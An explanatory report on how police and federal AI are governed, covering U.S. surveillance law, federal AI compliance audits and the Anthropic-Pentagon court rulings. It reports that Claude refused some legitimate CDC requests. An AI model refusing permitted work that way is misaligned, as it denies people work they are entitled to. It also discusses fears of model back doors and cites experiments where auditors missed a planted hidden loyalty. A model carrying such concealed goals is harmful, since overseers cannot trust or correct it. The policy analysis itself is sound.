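No statute specifically governed police face recognition in England and Wales when the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. Forces relied on their common-law powers, general laws on data protection, equality and human rights, and their own policies.

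### American state laws and the Idaho gap

Congress has not passed a law on police use of license-plate readers. The Spokesman-Review, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that more than a dozen states have laws on plate readers, face recognition, drones or related technology. New Hampshire required police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matched an alert, while a 2018 Georgia law let police keep one for up to 30 months.

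Laws in California and Utah require police officers who use generative AI to write a report to disclose that they used it and to review the text for accuracy. California's law also requires the department to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and the two can be compared to see whether the officer or the software added a false statement. If a product discards its drafts, the department has to save them some other way.

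Misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime in Idaho, and the attorney general's office could not prove that the sheriff who had searched for his wife's car had committed a crime. Without a specific law, prosecutors have to use more general ones. Stalking laws typically require proof that the conduct alarmed or distressed the victim, which is hard to provide if she didn't know about the searches. Hacking laws typically punish people who enter a system without permission, but a sheriff has a valid login.

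The US Supreme Court interpreted the federal hacking law this way in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The court ruled that he had not broken that law, because he was entitled to obtain such records, even though his reason was improper.

Even under a law like Georgia's, which covers misuse of plate readers, the prosecutor has to prove that the search had an improper purpose. That is hard if the officer has a plausible excuse, such as the Idaho sheriff's claim that he was testing the system. An agency can discipline an officer without proving a crime, but sheriffs are elected, so they usually have no superior who can fire them.

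### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from the phone company. Agencies can often buy similar information from data brokers, which collect it from phone apps. The agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers data the government demands, not data that anyone can buy. Critics reply that a phone's movements reveal just as much about its owner either way. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

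A 2023 audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had all failed to follow privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data. One employee had used the data to track co-workers, much as some police officers have used license plate readers.

AI makes purchased data more useful because it can combine scattered records into an account of one person's life. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Her warning is about the military, but a police force that bought the same data could use similar models.

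In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) calls for independent oversight of the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies handle personal records, and for the Act to cover more data. Requiring a warrant for purchased data would restrain agencies more directly, because a judge would decide before an agency saw the data.

### The federal memo and its waivers

Federal law enforcement agencies also have to follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the minimum practices:

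- testing before use
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for harm
- training for the staff who use it
- fail-safes that minimize harm
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a way for users to give feedback

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the system. They must also publish a list of their AI uses every year, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The US rules are more open on this point than the EU's, which keep police systems in a non-public register. The memo does not bind state and local police.

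An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish the waiver with a justification. The public can then object, but the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP and ICE, widened its chief AI officer's powers. Its revised directive lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that this provision alarmed experts.

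To waive a requirement, the officer must consult relevant officials, record the technical and operational reasons, and stay within the law and governmentwide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive still forbids arrests, searches and seizures based solely on AI output. But that ban is one of the department's requirements, so the officer appears able to waive it too. If that happened, the Constitution would be the main remaining protection against such an arrest.

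DHS also narrowed its rule on human oversight. The older version required oversight whenever AI contributed to a significant or final decision, while the new one requires it only for high-impact AI. To avoid this requirement, an agency could argue that a face match is only a lead and that the agent's own investigation is the "principal basis" for the arrest. In some cases, police have arrested people after a false match with little further investigation.

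### How many agencies complied

FedScoop contacted 28 federal agencies around the April 2026 deadline. Some had met the requirements, some were still working on them, some had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its published list showed that no independent review was complete.

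DHS has more than 50 high-impact AI uses but did not publish its safeguards until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. OMB had told agencies to stop using any system that did not comply by April 3. The delay doesn't prove that DHS lacked safeguards in the meantime, but the public had no way to check.

The July list also downgraded some systems. CBP reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier list of safeguards. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop. DHS did give a reason for downgrading a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, saying the database's output was not a principal basis for any decision.

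*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

These checks relied largely on what agencies published or told reporters. Inspectors can ask for internal records, and they have also found gaps. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five high-impact AI systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select work, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests. The IRS is not a police force, but legal scholars have cited audit selection as one way a president could secretly target opponents, and missing records would make it harder for an investigator to rule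 that out.

IRS staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, which may be true. Audits of this kind mostly show whether an agency documented its precautions, so they can't show how often a system treated someone unfairly.

In an earlier audit in 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the use of face recognition by seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had begun using outside face-recognition services without requiring staff to take training in the technology. Agencies with records had run about 60,000 searches without such a requirement, and by April 2023 only two of the seven had one.

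Data-protection authorities, unlike auditors, can issue fines. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, roughly $300,000, for using the face-recognition service Clearview AI. The authority found that some employees had used the service without authorization and that the police had not assessed the risks.

An inspection also depends on the agency's cooperation. In September 2026 GAO finished an 18-month audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, handled agencies' data. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it at all. GAO could not determine whether the agencies had protected the public's data. Similarly, the FBI gave its inspector general one page when asked for its analysis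 of surveillance threats.

### Bans, permits and inspections

A ban is the easiest of these rules to enforce, since a force can't misuse a live face-recognition system it doesn't have. It is also the least flexible, because without exceptions it would stop police from scanning a station for a kidnapped child. If the law allows exceptions, someone has to decide whether each one applies.

Advance permission gives that decision to an outsider. It suits powers that police use rarely and on many people at once, such as live face recognition, because one application can cover a whole operation. It would be much harder to apply to plate searches. Norfolk's police ran about 315 a day, so a judge who spent five minutes on each would need more than 26 hours to review one day's searches. A legislature could require permission only for long-term tracking of one car, which would catch stalkers without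 affecting most searches.

Inspections after use interfere least with police work, but they can easily miss problems. If an agency has 50 AI systems, five of which break the rules, an inspector who examines five at random has about a 58 percent chance of missing all the bad ones. Examining 20 would reduce that chance to about 7 percent but take four times as much work.

Police and their suppliers argue that strict rules keep officers from using tools that help people. The Spokesman-Review cites Flock's claim that its network has helped agencies find missing people and connect cases across jurisdictions. AI companies also say their products reduce paperwork and that officers remain responsible for checking the results.

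The argument against requiring prior approval is strongest in emergencies, which is why the EU lets police act first and request approval within 24 hours. There is less evidence about routine work. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or dropped every use that did not meet the federal standards. This shows that rules can stop an agency from using AI, but not whether the public lost anything useful. A fair test would compare how many cases were solved and how often AI was misused in similar departments under different rules.

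Some police leaders prefer to adopt AI slowly. Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, are still exploring it for tasks such as translation and report writing, and a captain there told the news service Stateline that the department wanted to adopt it safely. Local governments can withdraw a tool without waiting for a legislature to act. At least 30 cities ended or canceled Flock contracts between early 2025 and February 2026.

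Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong protections for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

### What the next Congress plans to investigate

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 3, 2027, and can then issue subpoenas, which legally compel people to testify or hand over documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Many of the entries from late November concern the chip company Nvidia, not police AI.

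On November 18, Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois named "illegal and unconstitutional surveillance" by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its contractors among her priorities. A week later, the tracker recorded a letter from Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats to 12 DHS contractors, including Flock, Axon, Clearview AI and Palantir. The lawmakers asked about the companies' DHS contracts since January 2025, their handling of data and their nondisclosure agreements.

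The companies can decline to answer a letter. Ramirez is seeking to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, where she would be better placed to press for subpoenas.

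## Contracts and court rulings on whether supplier or state sets the limits

A contract can limit what an agency does with an AI system even where no law does. For example, a company might sell face-recognition software on condition that police never use it at protests. A lawful-use clause rules out such conditions by letting the government use the system for any lawful purpose.

In 2026 two federal courts ruled on a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over such a clause. The contract was for military work, but the government has drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, including those that do police work.

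### How the dispute unfolded

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, without treating these bans as a security risk.

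That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" and remove every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

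The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo dated March 2 that called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still discussing: "I think we are very close here."

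Hegseth had relied on two laws. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of them, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

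### What a supplier can enforce

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection:

- Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which can lead it to refuse a request.
- Separate safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene.
- Customers accept a usage policy that forbids certain applications.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its monitoring safeguard recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or read the Pentagon's prompts. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

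If a police force accepted the same terms and then used Claude to track every protester in a city, Anthropic might never find out. The ban would still give an honest official a reason to object, and it could give Anthropic grounds to end the contract if the tracking became public.

A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so even if the supplier doesn't know about them, but the training can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected bad intent.

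### No back door into deployed models

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain back doors, which are hidden ways for someone, such as the supplier, to get into a system or control it.

Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it for use on the Pentagon's systems. The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

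By late March, Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and was warning instead that it might tamper with a future version. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, replied that many suppliers of defense software could try the same, so the risk did not distinguish Anthropic from them.

Lin's finding rests on the government's failure to offer evidence that its tests were inadequate, so it doesn't prove that testing would catch a tampered model. Lamerton and Roger's experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, because standard questions never revealed the loyalty they had planted when the auditor didn't know whom it favored.

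The finding also doesn't apply to most police software. Flock's license plate records are stored in Amazon's cloud, and the company needs no hidden back door to change how officers search at thousands of agencies at once. To get the Pentagon's protection, a police department would have to run the software where the supplier couldn't reach it and test each new version, and few departments have the staff to do this.

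A supplier can also influence a product before delivery. Axon sells tasers as well as its report-writing software, Draft One. It could in principle train the software to describe taser use in words that favor the weapon, though the Anthropic case provides no evidence about whether any police supplier has done this. An officer reviewing the draft might not notice a slight slant, and Axon doesn't store the original for a defense lawyer to check later.

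### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech.

Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way even if the speech had not occurred.

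Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the company's hostility in the press was one reason its risk level had risen. The punishment also came one day after Amodei's public statement.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. Lin disagreed, because the bans had been in place for two years without alarming anyone and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found it hard to reconcile Michael's friendly email with his memo.

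Lin found other faults:

- The government gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before acting, as the Fifth Amendment required.
- Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered any.
- Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.
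- Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, as the government conceded.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not decide that a supplier has a right to set limits. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of EFF, which had supported Anthropic in court. But he noted that Lin left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech. A police supplier could therefore rely on her ruling if an agency punished it for criticism, but not if the agency just bought a competitor's product.

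### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Under that act, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took the word to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. National Law Review reports that, on this reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority held that the law applied to Anthropic's actions regardless of its reasons.

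Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The court also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every system using Claude.

The majority cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. The incident appears less serious in Lin's order, where Lin wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in an operation but took no action, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

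The two courts also focused on different stages. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model after delivering it, while Katsas stressed what the company can build in beforehand. These descriptions can both be accurate, because a supplier with no back door can still decide during training which tasks its next model will refuse.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words:

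| | Section 3252, the law in Lin's case | Section 4713, the law in the D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
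| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

"Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy, while "any person" and "manipulate" can describe a company that openly adjusts its own product. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive by Anthropic, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

The wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed over the Constitution. Both had to explain why Hegseth signed the same decision on March 3, and their explanations conflict. Lin found that he designated Anthropic because of its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term, and that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy on AI safety for years before then. The two courts were not judging exactly the same conduct, since Lin's case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with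 Anthropic.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagreed about whether the missing procedures mattered. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered the omissions harmless because additional procedure would not have changed his decision.

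Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive, subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, even if its restrictions are lawful and it applies them openly.

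According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could extend to an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or to a developer that can send out updates. Either might count as a supply-chain risk. Those descriptions fit many companies that sell software to the police.

Both cases may still be ongoing. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling. In the other case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic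 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### What a military contract means for the police

The clearest link to law enforcement is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). After Trump's order, DHS leaders gave instructions to block everyone in the department, including immigration agents, from using Anthropic's tools. The block came from the president's order, not from a refusal by Claude or a decision by Anthropic.

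Lin ruled that DHS and seven other civilian agencies acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products under that order. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, is not on MeriTalk's list of the eight. DHS can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic could have affected local police, because a company that sold equipment to the military would also have had to stop using Claude in its police software. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and other federal work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

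The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may matter more to police in the long run. Section 3252 covers only the Pentagon's national security systems, but other federal agencies can use section 4713. DHS could try to use it against a supplier whose model refused to help with surveillance. DHS would have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, which would be harder for software that summarizes case files than for a weapons system. City and county police cannot use section 4713, but they can refuse to renew a contract.

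### The draft clause for civilian agencies

On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also bar the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

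These terms would override the supplier's usual ones. They would also apply when a contractor builds its product on another company's model, so a firm selling case-search software would have to secure the same rights from the model's developer.

The clause could apply to local police because it defines the government as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two federal laws, one of which lets state and local governments buy certain technology that way. A city police department that bought its AI through GSA might therefore receive the same license as a federal agency.

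GSA took comments on the clause until March 20. It planned to add the clause to all its Multiple Award Schedule contracts, standing agreements that many agencies buy from, and give contractors 60 days to accept, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Contractors can ask for an exception, but Venable notes that GSA often refuses.

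Suppose an agency asks a model to list everyone who has criticized the mayor online, and the model declines. Under the draft, the supplier would have to switch off a separate filter that enforces its own policy, but would not have to retrain the model if the refusal came from its training. The D.C. Circuit, however, treated training of this kind as a form of manipulation that could justify excluding a supplier. A model could therefore meet the terms of the contract and still give an agency grounds to exclude its maker.

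A law-following AI, which refuses orders that break certain laws, might be compatible with the draft, since the license covers only lawful purposes. But the draft doesn't define "lawful Government purpose", and Venable asks what would happen if a contractor and the government disagreed about what it means. An agency could treat a model's refusal as the supplier's policy even if the supplier said the model was obeying the law.

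Other parts of the draft would help an agency control its supplier:

- The system would have to summarize the steps it took to reach an answer.
- The agency could run its own tests at any time.
- The supplier would have to report within seven days any change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails.
- On request, the supplier would have to document known biases, including commercial ones, which could help reveal a report-writing tool that favored its maker's products.

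All this information would go to the agency. The draft would also bar the supplier's staff from looking at government data unless strictly necessary. That would protect investigations and the people named in them, but make the supplier less likely to notice an unlawful operation. The clause does not provide for warning anyone outside the government, so it would do little to restrain commanders who misused the system.

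An agency and its supplier could agree to change the license terms for a particular order, so a police agency could still ask for a ban on mass surveillance in its contract.

### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

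The argument applies to policing as well. Voters can remove a sheriff or a mayor, but not the head of an AI company. If suppliers set the limits, two neighboring towns could have different rules because they bought different products, and those rules could change if the companies were sold. The problem is worse in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Police searching for a kidnapped child could not wait for a company's permission.

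However, the state already has a simpler remedy in buying from another supplier. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. By June, according to MeriTalk, Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI and Google among the replacements. The option to switch answers much of the complaint that one company held a veto, at least where competing products are good enough.

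The same fact weakens the case for relying on suppliers to set limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other companies had never raised the concerns it had. If one supplier refuses to help with mass surveillance but its competitors agree to help, the public gets some delay and publicity, but no lasting protection.

The best argument for supplier limits is that "lawful" can permit a great deal. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the current rules. Agencies already buy phone location data without a warrant and argue that this is legal. Under a lawful-use clause, they could have a model combine that data with license plate records and social media posts to reconstruct the daily life of everyone in a city. The clause would allow this if the agencies' reading of the law is right, and even if it is wrong,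 the surveillance could continue until a court ruled against it.

Anthropic also made a technical argument to the Pentagon, saying that its proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A supplier is well placed to give such a warning, but a limit justified this way should end once the model becomes reliable enough. Anthropic also described its limits as essential to its values, and a more reliable model would not remove that objection.

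Congress could set the limits itself. This would answer the strongest objection on each side, because elected representatives would make the decision and the rule would bind every supplier and agency it covered. Guariglia of EFF asked for something close to this in his June testimony to a House subcommittee. He also argues that companies should not be penalized for refusing to take part in mass surveillance, so in his view a supplier should remain free to set stricter limits than the law does.

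A statute would still need someone to enforce it, and it could take years to pass. The 2024 bill to stop warrantless purchases of data never passed the Senate.
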